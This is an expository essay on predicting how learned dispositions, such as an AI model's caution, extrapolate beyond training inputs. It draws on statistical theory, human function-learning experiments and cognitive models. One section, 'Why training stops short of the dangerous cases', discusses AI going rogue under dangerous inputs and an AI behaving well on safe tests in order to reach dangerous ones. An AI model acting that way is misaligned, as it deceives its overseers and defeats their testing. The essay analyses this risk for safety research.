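# Predicting when learned dispositions extrapolate beyond the range of training inputs

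## What does it mean for a disposition to extrapolate?

People and machines learn from limited sets of examples, and both eventually face cases beyond those examples. A nurse who has seen how patients respond to one to ten milligrams of a drug may have to guess the effect of forty. Mathematicians would call what the nurse has learned a function, a rule that assigns an output (the effect) to every input (the dose). The training range is the span of input values that occurred during learning, here one to ten milligrams. Responding to a new input inside that range, such as 6.5 milligrams, is called interpolation, and responding to one outside it is called extrapolation.

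Known cases constrain an interpolated answer from both sides, while an extrapolated answer has known cases on only one side. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee about answers there has to rest on an added assumption. Flexible learners such as neural networks make almost no assumptions of their own, and Engelke and colleagues think this makes them good at interpolation but "arbitrary" beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, are less pessimistic. They grant that a network can do almost anything outside its training data, but argue that the training procedure favors some functions over others. If that is right, behavior beyond the training range has a pattern that one can hope to predict.

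A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, scores the error of each output (the score is called the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Drawing from those probabilities repeatedly produces new text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, then usually train it further on a smaller, targeted set of data, a step called fine-tuning. Much of the behavior that users notice as politeness or moral restraint comes from fine-tuning.

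### Caution as a curve

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. We can't observe a disposition directly, so we infer it from patterns of behavior across many prompts and contexts, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) explains. That makes it natural to treat a disposition as a function too, one that maps situations to actions or their probabilities.

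Caution with money is an example of a disposition. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an agent that prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing, and so gives up $10 on average in exchange for certainty. If we scale both sums up together and record how often the agent takes the sure thing at each size, we can plot a curve with the stakes (how much the agent can gain or lose) along the bottom and the probability of the cautious choice up the side. If training covered sums up to $100, whether the agent will stay cautious over a billion dollars depends on how the curve continues past $100.

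Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built a formal model of such tendencies, which they call propensities. They start from a standard formula in educational testing, which gives the probability of success on a test item as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the test taker's level, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This formula suits ability, since more of it never hurts, but too much of a propensity such as caution can lower the chance of success. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only when θ, now the level of the propensity, lies within a band. In their example, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, $30 with probability one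 half, and $500 with probability one in a hundred, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless agent chooses the $500 gamble and an overly timid one takes the $10. The band of caution that leads to the best choice runs from −3 to 1 on their scale.

They prompted language models from six families to lean one way or the other, then estimated θ for each. The estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks not used in the estimation, which is good evidence that dispositions in language models are stable enough to measure. But their statistical model gives each system a single θ for caution, regardless of how much money is at stake. If an agent became less cautious as the sums grew, it would need a different θ at each size, and a value estimated at $30 would overstate its caution at $30 million.

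### Three patterns beyond the range

Suppose a learner sees a spring stretch by two centimeters for every kilogram hung on it, with weights from 1 to 10 kilograms, and then has to predict the stretch at 100. (Psychologists put much the same task to people, with bars of different lengths in place of weights.)

In linear continuation, the response keeps changing at a constant rate, so the learner keeps adding two centimeters per kilogram and predicts 200 centimeters. In saturation, the response levels off at a limiting value, perhaps 21 centimeters, slightly above the largest stretch in training. In reversion, the response gradually returns to a constant default as inputs become less familiar. One candidate is the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimize average training loss if the learner had to ignore its input. For squared error, that answer is the mean of the training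 outputs, which is 11 centimeters for this spring.

None of these answers is right for a real spring, which would probably deform or snap at 100 kilograms. The patterns describe what the learner does, whether or not its predictions are accurate. They are also hard to tell apart near the edge of the training range. At 11 kilograms the predictions might be 22, 20.5 and 20, so a test there would reveal very little about which pattern the learner follows.

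A probability cannot exceed 1, so for a disposition the straight line has to describe the score that goes into the logistic function. Suppose an agent's score for the cautious choice is 0 at stakes of $1 and rises by 1.1 with each tenfold increase. The agent chooses cautiously half the time at $1, three quarters of the time at $10 and nine times in ten at $100, where its training stops. The table compares the two invented cases. The default in the last row is the agent's average rate of caution in training, assuming the training stakes were spread evenly over the tenfold steps.

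| Pattern | Predicted stretch at 100 kg (training: 1 to 10 kg) | Probability of the cautious choice at $1 billion (training: $1 to $100) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear continuation | 200 cm | 0.99995 |
| Saturation | about 21 cm | about 0.9 |
| Reversion | 11 cm | about 0.73 |

At a billion dollars, the same training record is compatible with one reckless choice in twenty thousand, one in ten, or more than one in four. Linear continuation gives the lowest rate of reckless choices here only because caution rose with the stakes during training. If caution had been falling, linear continuation would have led to almost none at a billion dollars. The choice of scale also matters, because a line that is straight when the stakes are plotted in tenfold steps is sharply curved when they are plotted in dollars.

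### Outside of what?

With a single input such as weight, the end of the training range is clear enough. With many inputs, researchers draw the boundary in two ways. Xu and colleagues use the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that the process that generates the training data can produce. They measure a network's extrapolation error as its average loss on inputs outside that set. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the convex hull, the smallest set that contains all the training points and has no dents or holes. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

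Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) remark in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* that the definitions are not fully compatible. If a medical study enrolls only people aged 20 to 30 and 50 to 60, a patient of 40 lies outside the support but inside the hull. Conversely, if river levels have no fixed upper limit, a record flood lies inside the support but outside the hull, because it is higher than anything in the data. For practical purposes, Engelke and colleagues favor judging extrapolation relative to the observed data, so the record flood would count as extrapolation.

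The convex hull also poses a problem when the inputs have many dimensions, because almost every new input then lies outside it. A point is inside only if it is no more extreme than the training inputs in any direction, and each added dimension adds directions in which it could be. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is also near its surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this fact to argue that even ordinary generalization requires extrapolation. In a 100-dimensional cube, the central region that spans 90 percent of the width in each dimension holds about 0.003 percent of the volume.

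Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of the training set if the set has more than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points, and almost surely outside if it has fewer. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. They found a similar pattern in real data. When they reduced images of handwritten digits to 10 randomly mixed measurements each, 83 percent of the new images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 12 percent at 20 measurements and 0 percent at 30. Since networks classify such images very well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will fail.

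Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that Balestriero and colleagues had measured in the wrong space. He compressed the activity of the 128-unit last hidden layer of image classifiers to eight numbers, sometimes four, while preserving accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that data that vary along a single curve still fill many dimensions if the curve bends through them. The two papers disagree about whether one may straighten the curve before drawing the hull, which cannot be settled by geometry alone. They agree that lying inside the hull predicts accuracy poorly, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training examples predicts it better.

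For a language model, the convex hull of the training data is nearly useless as a warning sign. Prompts have so many dimensions that a $50 gamble in new wording would count as extrapolation just as surely as a billion-dollar gamble. It is more useful to choose one meaningful, ordered dimension, such as dose, money, number of lives or severity of harm, and check whether the new value lies within the range seen in training. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) uses a similar setup, in which one variable moves outside the support of the training data while another, which determines the category, stays fixed. It notes that the problem even then has no determinate answer without assumptions about how the new case relates to the old ones.

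Strong assumptions about a function can make it possible to guarantee accuracy outside the training range. The usual guarantees in machine learning bound the error on new data by the error on familiar data plus a penalty for the distance between the two, so they are uninformative when that distance is large. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) proved a much stronger guarantee for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. For suitable functions of this class, the error on a box larger than the training box still shrinks toward zero as training examples accumulate, even if every test point lies outside the training data. The smoother the function, the larger the box can be. Many problems in physics and engineering fit the smoothness assumption, but it is much less clear that a language model's caution does,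 since changing a few words in a prompt can sometimes flip the model's answer.

### Why training stops short of the dangerous cases

Anyone unsure how a spring behaves under 100 kilograms can hang the weight and look, but developers can't run that kind of test for the most serious kinds of AI misconduct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the problem in 2022 in point 10 of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's list of reasons to expect catastrophe from very capable AI. Ordinary training lets a system act, then corrects it when the result is bad. Developers can't do that with an action that kills or permanently disempowers them. Good conduct must therefore come from training in safe conditions and carry over "across a big distributional shift to dangerous conditions". Point 11 adds that each training case must also take few resources, since developers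 need a great many of them.

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, called this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He defines dangerous inputs as situations in which an AI could actually succeed at going rogue. The AI has to reject that option the first time it meets such an input, after being trained and tested only on safe ones. He does not think this is hopeless. He is confident, for example, that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually encounter, not on every imaginable one.

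The comparison with Bob helps less than it seems to, because trust in a friend draws on introspection and on a long historical record of what people do when much is at stake. Carlsmith acknowledges that we have neither for a new kind of AI, but he points out that researchers can put an AI through far more test situations than any human undergoes. That is a real advantage, with one large exception. An AI could behave well on safe inputs in order to reach the dangerous ones, and more safe tests would then only add misleading evidence.

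### More of the same, or something different

A new case can differ from the training cases only in magnitude, or it can differ in kind. If a model is trained on choices like $40 for sure or an even chance of $100, multiplying both sums by a million changes only the magnitude. A choice between continued obedience and a gamble on escaping the developer's control is different in kind.

Statisticians who study extremes have a precise version of this distinction. They treat an input as a list of numbers, **x**, and split it into its length, ‖**x**‖, and its direction, **x**/‖**x**‖. Multiplying every number by ten changes the length but not the direction. Engelke and colleagues review a 2018 result by Jalalzai and colleagues on sorting very large inputs into two classes. Jalalzai and colleagues proved that if the extremes of the data settle into a stable form, the best rule far from the center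 depends only on direction. Under that assumption, the rule saturates, and a learner can work it out from moderately large examples. The proof does not cover directions that are missing from the examples.

Dangerous inputs tend to differ from training inputs in both magnitude and kind. According to point 12 of the MIRI list, a more intelligent system has external and internal options that a weaker one lacks, so the situations themselves change as the stakes rise. Experiments that train a model to be risk-averse over small sums and then test it on enormous ones keep the form of the choice nearly fixed, so they can isolate the effect of magnitude. But a model that passes them may still fail when it meets an option unlike any in its training.

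## How do people continue a relation past the values they have seen?

Psychologists can isolate the effect of magnitude in function learning experiments, where they teach people an invented relation between two quantities and then ask about values that were not in the lessons. Much later work builds on the experiment in *Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), in which 108 students at Purdue University learned how the dose of an unknown substance affects a person's arousal. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar showing the dose on a scale of 0 to 100 and filled in a second bar to predict the arousal on a scale of 0 to 250. A third bar then showed the correct answer.

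Every student did 200 of these trials, all with doses between 30 and 70, and then 45 unannounced trials without feedback. Fifteen of these used new doses inside the training range, fifteen used doses from 1 to 29, and fifteen doses from 71 to 99.

The students were in three groups of 36, each with a different relation to learn. One group had a straight line, *y* = 2.2*x* + 30. Another had an exponential curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens out towards 200. The last had a quadratic curve, *y* = 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12, an arch that peaks at a dose of 50. Within each group, some students saw only 8 different doses many times each, while others saw 20 or 50 different doses fewer times each.

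By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale. On new doses inside the range it was 3.2, so students interpolated almost as well as they remembered. Outside the range, their answers went far beyond any output they had seen and in the right direction, but the errors were larger. Students guessed too low for the straight line and too high for both curves, at both ends of the scale. Training on more distinct doses from the same range made no reliable difference to accuracy outside it.

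DeLosh and colleagues repeated the quadratic condition with 24 new students. This time the story was about a growth hormone and plant height, and the students were told to memorize each pair, with no hint that the two were related. They overestimated the curve by about as much as before. People seem to extrapolate this way whether or not anyone asks them to look for a rule.

### How straight is the continuation?

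Both curves in this experiment bend downward, like a dome, so a tangent lies above the curve everywhere except where it touches. Anyone who continues in a straight line from either edge of the training range will therefore guess too high. The errors for both curves are in this direction, as expected if people extrapolate linearly.

For the quadratic curve we can also check the size. At a dose of 70, where training stopped, the curve has a height of 210 − 20²/12 = 176.7 and a slope of −2 × 20/12 = −3.33. A learner who kept that slope would predict 176.7 − 3.33(*x* − 70) for a higher dose *x*. At 99, the highest dose in the test, that comes to 80, while the true value is 210 − 49²/12 = 9.9. Since the curve is symmetrical, the same two numbers hold at a dose of 1. (At a dose of 100 they would be about 77 and 2.)

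| | Dose of 1 | Dose of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| True curve | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Tangent from the edge of training | 80 | 80 |
| Average answer, 29 students who extrapolated at both ends | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Average answer, the same 29 plus two who did not extrapolate at all | 71.7 | 88.7 |

At the high end, the 29 students' average prediction is almost exactly on the tangent. At the low end, it is about a quarter of the way from the tangent to the true curve. The low-end result fits *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), which describes average predictions for quadratic relations as falling between the true curve and a straight line fitted to the nearest training points.

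The close match at the high end is partly luck. Students saw only separate examples, not a tangent, and a line through the last two doses in the 8-dose condition would reach the nineties at a dose of 99. Linear continuation also describes the group better than it describes each student. Some students followed the true curve very closely, so others must have answered well above 81 to bring the average there.

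### The group with the easiest rule

The straight-line group is harder to explain, because these students only had to continue the same line. DeLosh and colleagues concluded that many of them had either not learned the linear rule or not applied it, since their answers deviated from it as soon as the doses were outside the training range.

The response bar may partly explain why the average falls below the right answer. At a dose of 99 the right answer is 247.8, and the bar ends at 250. A student could overshoot by only about two units but undershoot by more than two hundred, so even ordinary imprecision would lower the average. Reluctance to fill a bar almost to its end would also lower it. Both effects should be weaker at lower doses. At a dose of 80, for example, the right answer is 206, which leaves 44 units of room.

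The limits of the bar can't explain why students answered too low at the low end. The right answer at a dose of 1 is 32.2, which leaves far more room above than below, so the limits would tend to raise the average. The upper limit may have added to the underestimation of high doses, but something else also lowered students' answers.

A likely explanation for the answers at low doses is that people expect a dose of zero to produce no output. According to Lucas and colleagues, Kwantes and Neal found in 2006 that people's extrapolations tend towards rising lines that pass through zero. The line in this experiment meets the vertical axis at 30, so this tendency would produce answers that are too low for small doses. It would not explain the answers at high doses, because a line from zero through the middle of the training data would reach 277 at a dose of 99, which is too high and does not fit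 on the bar.

### The line people bring with them

If people expect a rising line through zero before they see any data, that expectation should affect their predictions most when the data are hard to recall. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, tested this with 322 people online. Each person learned 40 points on a straight line, a quadratic curve or a wave, then predicted 40 more. Some worked with bars, as in the older experiments. Others placed dots on a graph, and half of this group saw each dot vanish as soon as they placed it.

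On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 for people who could see all their earlier dots, and 0.19 both for people whose dots vanished and for people who used bars. Relying on memory therefore increased the error, and the format made little difference. The straight line in this experiment was deliberately shallower than *y* = *x*, and people who had to rely on memory tended to drift from it towards *y* = *x*. So part of the linear bias found with bars comes from people forgetting the examples and falling back on their prior expectation.

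The expectation shows most clearly in the chains of learners that Lucas and colleagues describe, in which each person's answers became the next person's lessons. The influence of what the first learner saw fades along such a chain, leaving only the expectation that the learners share. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points, but later learners in all of them tended to end up with a rising line of slope one through zero. Falling lines also survived for a while, which suggests that people find them plausible, but less so than rising ones.

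People's expectations also depend on what they think the quantities are. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues (1997), in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, give the example of price and quality. Most people assume that the two rise together, so they learn the opposite relation slowly, though they do eventually learn it. When the story describing the quantities is neutral, learners' first answers usually look like a rising line even if the true relation is S-shaped, and they approach the true shape only with practice.

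Learning a relation well inside the training range can hide people's earlier beliefs about it, but does not erase them. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* (Byun, 1995) varied how well a relation agreed with what people already believed. Even people who had learned the relation very well tended to fall back on their earlier beliefs when they had to extrapolate.

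This complicates the distinction between linear continuation and reversion. People in these experiments do return to a default, but that default is usually a sloping line rather than a constant. Someone who learns a relation close to *y* = *x* would give the same answers whether they were extending the data or returning to the default. Only a relation with a different slope, like the one León Villagrá and colleagues used, can distinguish the two explanations.

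### Growth, waves and overlapping lines

Extending a curve with a straight line gives values that are too high if the curve flattens out and too low if it accelerates. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people grossly underestimate exponential growth, whether they see it as numbers or as a graph. About a quarter of the people who worked with numbers gave statistically sound answers. The errors were considerably smaller when the series decreased.

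Predictions for a downward series can still be badly wrong if the fall speeds up. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, asked 511 people online to predict the decline of three bacteria cultures that shrank slowly at first and then collapsed. Participants saw the correct count at eight points in time and then predicted five later ones. For the steepest culture, the true count at the last point was 34, while a straight line extended from the end of training would have given about 500.

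Said and Fischer measured each person's error relative to the true counts. The average error was 0.3 for the gentlest culture and 8.9 for the steepest. On the steepest culture, continuing in a straight line would have given an error of about 6, and repeating the last known count would have given about 13. The average learner did worse than a straight line but better than no extrapolation. This could mean that most people drew too shallow a line, or that some people drew lines while others repeated the last known count.

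Relations that change direction are harder still. Busemeyer and colleagues rank relations from hardest to easiest to learn: waves, curves that turn once, falling relations, rising curves, and rising straight lines. But Bott and Heit (2004) found that people could extrapolate a repeating pattern with what Said and Fischer call surprising accuracy. León Villagrá and colleagues expected people who worked from memory to replace the wave with a rising line. Many kept going up and down instead, though often in the wrong places. The researchers suggest that people remember the general character of a relation better than its exact measurements.

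People can also hold more than one relation at once. Lucas and colleagues review three experiments by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004) in which learners answered as if several straight lines overlapped, although a single curve could have explained everything they had seen. In an earlier related study, people who learned how wind and slope affect the spread of a fire kept one rule for ordinary forest fires and another for back burns, which crews light to stop a larger fire.

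If a person uses the label on a case to choose between two rules, an extreme case with a different label may lead them to apply the other rule. An observer who had measured only the first rule would then predict the response by extrapolating the wrong one.

### Different learners, same training record

The most important result of the 1997 experiment, which averages hide, is that some people who had learned the same curve extrapolated differently. Everyone who learned the straight line or the exponential curve extrapolated in the same direction as their group. Among the 36 students who learned the quadratic curve, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five did so only for low doses, and two did not extrapolate at all. No case was borderline. DeLosh and colleagues stress that these differences had not appeared during training or interpolation.

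The table above allows a rough reconstruction of the answers of the two students who did not extrapolate. Adding them to the other 29 raises the average from 62.6 to 71.7 at one end and from 81.0 to 88.7 at the other, so their answers must have averaged about 200 at both ends. Saturation at the last known value would have given 177. The average of all the training outputs was just under 200, so these two students look more like cases of reversion to that average. Two people are too few to conclude much from, but saturation and reversion are easy to confuse on a graph because both can appear as a flat line.

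Later researchers found many more flat responders. They mostly trained people on inputs near the bottom of a V-shaped relation, so that anyone who understood the shape would predict much higher outputs further out. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* (McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, 2014) used extrapolation to sort people into rule learners, who look for a principle behind the examples, and exemplar learners, who memorize the examples. On later categorization tasks, rule learners were less easily misled by superficial resemblance to a training item.

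In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, Herzog and Goldwater (2025) repeated the V-shaped task with people recruited online. Participants predicted how much of one element a Martian organism would release after absorbing another. Training inputs ran from 80 to 120, with the bottom of the V at 100, and test inputs ran from 50 to 150. Of the 71 people who learned the task well enough to be included, 16 continued the V. Another 12 treated it as part of a zigzag and predicted that the outputs would come back down. The remaining 43 fitted neither rule, and their answers were fairly flat on average.

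The zigzag is a reasonable reading of the data. A zigzag would look exactly like a V between 80 and 120, so no amount of training inside that range could show which is right. An observer also cannot infer a lack of understanding from answers that stay within the familiar range, because the 12 zigzag learners had found a rule that happened to produce only such answers.

The 43 can't be compared directly with the two students of 1997, because the studies classified people differently. DeLosh and colleagues counted anyone whose answers went clearly beyond the trained outputs as extrapolating. Herzog and Goldwater first identified the people who followed one of two rules, then put everyone else in the exemplar group, including those who answered erratically. The shape of the relation and the source of the participants also differed. The share of people who stay flat seems to depend heavily on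 the task.

A given person's tendency to stay flat is somewhat more consistent. Herzog and Goldwater gave the same people four other tasks that distinguish learning a rule from memorizing examples, such as sorting pairs of shapes. Results on the V-shaped task had correlations of 0.24 to 0.40 with results on the others, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations indicate a shared tendency but are too weak to predict confidently what one person will do on the next task. McDaniel and colleagues had linked rule learning to working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once. Herzog and Goldwater found practically no correlation (0.03), though they hesitate to rule out a connection.

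The tendency has some consequences outside the laboratory. *Learning Introductory Biology* (McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier studies of chemistry students. Those who looked for principles in a laboratory task did better on exam questions that required them to apply what they knew to new problems. They did no better on questions that asked them to repeat what they had studied. An exam made only of familiar questions would not have shown the difference, just as the interpolation trials did not.

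But flat extrapolation is weaker evidence of ignorance than these labels suggest. After teaching people about the bacteria, Said and Fischer showed them six graphs and asked which one matched the process. More than a third of the people classified as exemplar learners from their predictions picked the graph with both the right shape and the right steepness. Guessing would have produced one in six, and a second experiment ruled out lucky guesses. Half of the participants saw the graphs before making their predictions, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy.

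A person can recognize the correct rule and still fail to follow it beyond the training range. Said and Fischer suggest that working out each new value may take too much effort, or that people may knowingly settle for a simpler line. Asking people which rule holds therefore does not reliably show how they will respond to cases outside their experience.

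## Why do people lean towards straight lines?

People continue most relations in a roughly straight line, even when the examples curve, while a minority give flat answers. To explain this, psychologists have written models, which are exact procedures for turning training examples into predictions. Many models can match what people do inside the training range, so they are best tested on their predictions outside it.

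### Finding the formula

The oldest proposal, which J. D. Carroll made in 1963, is that people assume a family of formulas and estimate the numbers in it from examples. DeLosh and colleagues tested a version with polynomials:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*x*² + … + *b*ₚ*x*ᵖ

The model adjusts the coefficients *b* after each example to reduce its error. Earlier authors had not specified how people would do this, so DeLosh and colleagues borrowed a procedure from engineering.

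With *p* = 1 for the straight line and *p* = 2 for the arch-shaped quadratic curve, the model found the right formula and extrapolated both perfectly. The students had fallen short of the line and overshot the arch. DeLosh and colleagues tried every value of *p* from 1 to 10, and none produced this pattern of errors. A variant by Koh and Meyer, which fits a polynomial to the logarithms of dose and response, did make errors, but some were in the opposite direction from the students', such as overshooting the line at high doses.

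### Storing the examples

The associative learning model (ALM) is a small neural network that stores links between inputs and outputs rather than a formula. For the 1997 experiment, it had 201 input units, one for each half step of dose from 0 to 100, and 251 output units, one for each level of arousal from 0 to 250.

When a dose *x* appears, each input unit becomes active according to how close its own dose *x*ᵢ is:

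*a*ᵢ = exp(−γ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)²)

The number γ sets how quickly the activity fades with distance. Each output unit then adds up the activity that reaches it over links of strength *w*ⱼᵢ:

*o*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*a*ᵢ

The model's average answer is the mean of all possible outputs *y*ⱼ, weighted by each unit's share of the total activity:

*m*(*x*) = Σⱼ *y*ⱼ*o*ⱼ / Σⱼ *o*ⱼ

During training, the correct answer activates the output units near it, each to some degree *f*ⱼ, and every link changes by

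Δ*w*ⱼᵢ = α(*f*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)*a*ᵢ

where α is the learning rate.

A dose of 40 also activates the units around 40, so learning about one dose changes the answers for its neighbors. This is how ALM interpolates. A dose of 99 barely activates any unit that took part in training, and the faint activity it does produce comes through links around 70, where training stopped. Dividing by the total turns even this faint activity into a full answer, so the network saturates, repeating roughly what it learned for 70. DeLosh and colleagues varied γ over a thousandfold range and never obtained substantial extrapolation.

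All this assumes that the links start at zero. Busemeyer and colleagues also ran ALM with starting links that encode *y* = *x*, to represent people's expectation of a rising line. The network then learned rising lines faster than falling ones, as people do. But training hardly changed the links for doses far outside the training range, so the network's answers for those doses fell back towards *y* = *x*. In the 1997 experiment, such a network would answer near 99 for a dose of 99, where the true line reaches 247.8 and the students answered well above 184, the highest output in training. So the same network can saturate or revert, depending on how its links are set before training.

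### Drawing a line through memories

DeLosh and colleagues' own proposal, the extrapolation-association model (EXAM), learns as ALM does but answers differently. It matches the new dose *x* to the most similar training dose *x*ᵢ (strictly, it chooses among the training doses with probabilities that depend on similarity). It then retrieves the stored answers for *x*ᵢ and the training doses on either side, and draws a line:

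*y* = *m*(*x*ᵢ) + (*x* − *x*ᵢ) × [*m*(*x*ᵢ₊₁) − *m*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)] / (*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ₋₁)

A dose at the edge of the training range has a neighbor on only one side, so the slope there comes from the last two doses. For students who saw 8 different doses of the arch, those were 64 and 69.5, with correct answers of 193.7 and 178.3. The line through these points falls by 2.79 for each unit of dose and reaches 96 at a dose of 99. For students who saw 20 or 50 doses, the last two are closer together, and the same calculation gives answers of 84 and 81 at a dose of 99. These differences are modest, which fits the finding that the number of doses had no reliable effect.

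The table compares the models on the arch. The middle column gives the average distance between a model's answers and the students' over the last 50 training trials, on the 250-unit scale. The last column follows from the equations, assuming each model has learned its training examples perfectly.

| | Distance from students' answers in training | Answer at a dose of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial model | 1.12 | 9.9 |
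| ALM | 1.07 | about 177 |
| EXAM | 1.07 | 81 to 96 |
| Students who extrapolated at both ends | | 81 |

The values in the middle column are so similar partly because DeLosh and colleagues adjusted every model until its error was below 1.2. Since every model could be adjusted this way, someone who had watched only the training trials would have had no good reason to prefer one over another, even though the models' predictions at 99 differ by as much as 167 units.

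Other evidence from inside the training range separates the models only slightly better. Lucas and colleagues compared how hard different relations are for people and models to learn. Within a given experiment, ALM's errors had an average correlation of 0.99 with people's errors, and a polynomial model's errors had one of 0.97. When they pooled all the experiments, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45, so difficulty does help somewhat to distinguish the models. But ALM, whose errors matched people's more closely, is the model that can't extrapolate.

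EXAM explains the students' answers less easily when the relation is a straight line. With perfect memory it would make no errors, because a line through any two points on a straight line is that same line, but the students answered too low at both ends. DeLosh and colleagues attribute this to incomplete learning. Doses at the edge of the training range have neighbors on only one side, so the network learns less about them from similar doses. Because the network's answers start at zero, its answers for these doses are still slightly too low when training ends. That flattens the slope at the high end and steepens it at the low end, which lowers the extrapolated answers at both. However, the effect appears only if learning is slow enough. When DeLosh and colleagues used one learning rate and one γ for all three relations, EXAM extended the line perfectly.

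EXAM can also describe people who give flat answers, if we assume they apply the slope only some of the time. Someone who never applies it gives much the same answers as ALM predicts. EXAM can't describe people who continue a wave or turn a V into a zigzag, because a straight line drawn from the edge of the training range never changes direction.

In *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005) gave the rule models more realistic learning mechanisms, and EXAM still performed better. But according to Lucas and colleagues, the improved polynomial model's extrapolations were also consistent with people's. The case against rules is therefore weaker than the 1997 results suggest. *Discontinuities in function learning* (Anderson and Seow, 2022) gives another reason to doubt that case. When Anderson and Seow repeated the V-shaped task, some participants'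 errors dropped abruptly, as would be expected if they had suddenly found a rule. In simulations, models that learn by gradual updates, as EXAM does, could not account for these drops.

### Choosing among several lines

None of these models explains why some people answer as if several lines overlapped. *Population of Linear Experts* (Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, 2004) presents a model, POLE, designed to explain this. Its "experts" are a large set of ready-made straight lines, and a gating network learns which lines have been accurate for which inputs.

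Harris and Minda (2005), in *Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts*, built two simpler relatives of POLE. In these, the probability of using line *k* is

*P*(*k*) = exp(φ*G*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φ*G*ⱼ)

where *G*ₖ is the gating network's score for that line at the current input, and φ sets how consistently the highest score wins. Once the model has chosen a line, it reads the answer off it.

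Because the choice is probabilistic, a model of this kind can give two quite different answers to the same input, as people sometimes do. POLE also reproduces much of what happens in chains of learners, including the stage where rising and falling lines overlap before the rising line takes over.

POLE's record on extrapolation is poorer. Lucas and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that its answers outside the training range deviate from people's. POLE has also been hard to replicate. Harris had Kalish's help and part of the original code, but could not make a new version behave as published without radically changing its settings. Harris and Minda tested one of their own models with over 20,000 random settings, and with about a fifth of them it reproduced people's order of difficulty for seven relations. That is a fairer test than using a single well-chosen setting, although it again concerns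 learning inside the training range.

### Rules and similarity as one calculation

Lucas, Griffiths, Williams and Kalish asked what an ideal learner would predict, given certain expectations about which relations are likely. They did not try to model the mental process.

Take a learner who expects a straight line, *y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*, but does not know the two coefficients. Suppose that the learner's beliefs about each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then, before any data arrive, the outputs at two inputs *x* and *x*′ have a covariance of 1 + *xx*′. (Covariance measures how strongly two uncertain quantities vary together.) We can now forget about lines and keep only the expression 1 + *xx*′, which states how similar we expect the outputs at any two inputs to be. Statisticians call such an expression a kernel, and the method that predicts from it Gaussian process regression.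 If the expected output before any data is zero and the examples contain no noise, the prediction for a new input is

**k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y**

where **y** lists the training outputs, **K** holds the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, and **k** holds its value for the new input paired with each training input.

The similarity calculation and the line-fitting calculation give identical answers. Conversely, every kernel corresponds to fitting some family of formulas, possibly with infinitely many terms. The long dispute over whether people use rules or similarity was therefore partly about two descriptions of the same thing. How a learner extrapolates depends on which kernel it has.

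Suppose a learner has seen a spring stretch by 2 centimeters under 1 kilogram and by 4 centimeters under 2 kilograms. With the linear kernel 1 + *xx*′, the entries of **K** are 2, 3, 3 and 5, and **K**⁻¹**y** is (−2, 2). For a weight of 4 kilograms, **k** is (5, 9), so the prediction is −2 × 5 + 2 × 9 = 8 centimeters, which lies on the straight line through the two observations.

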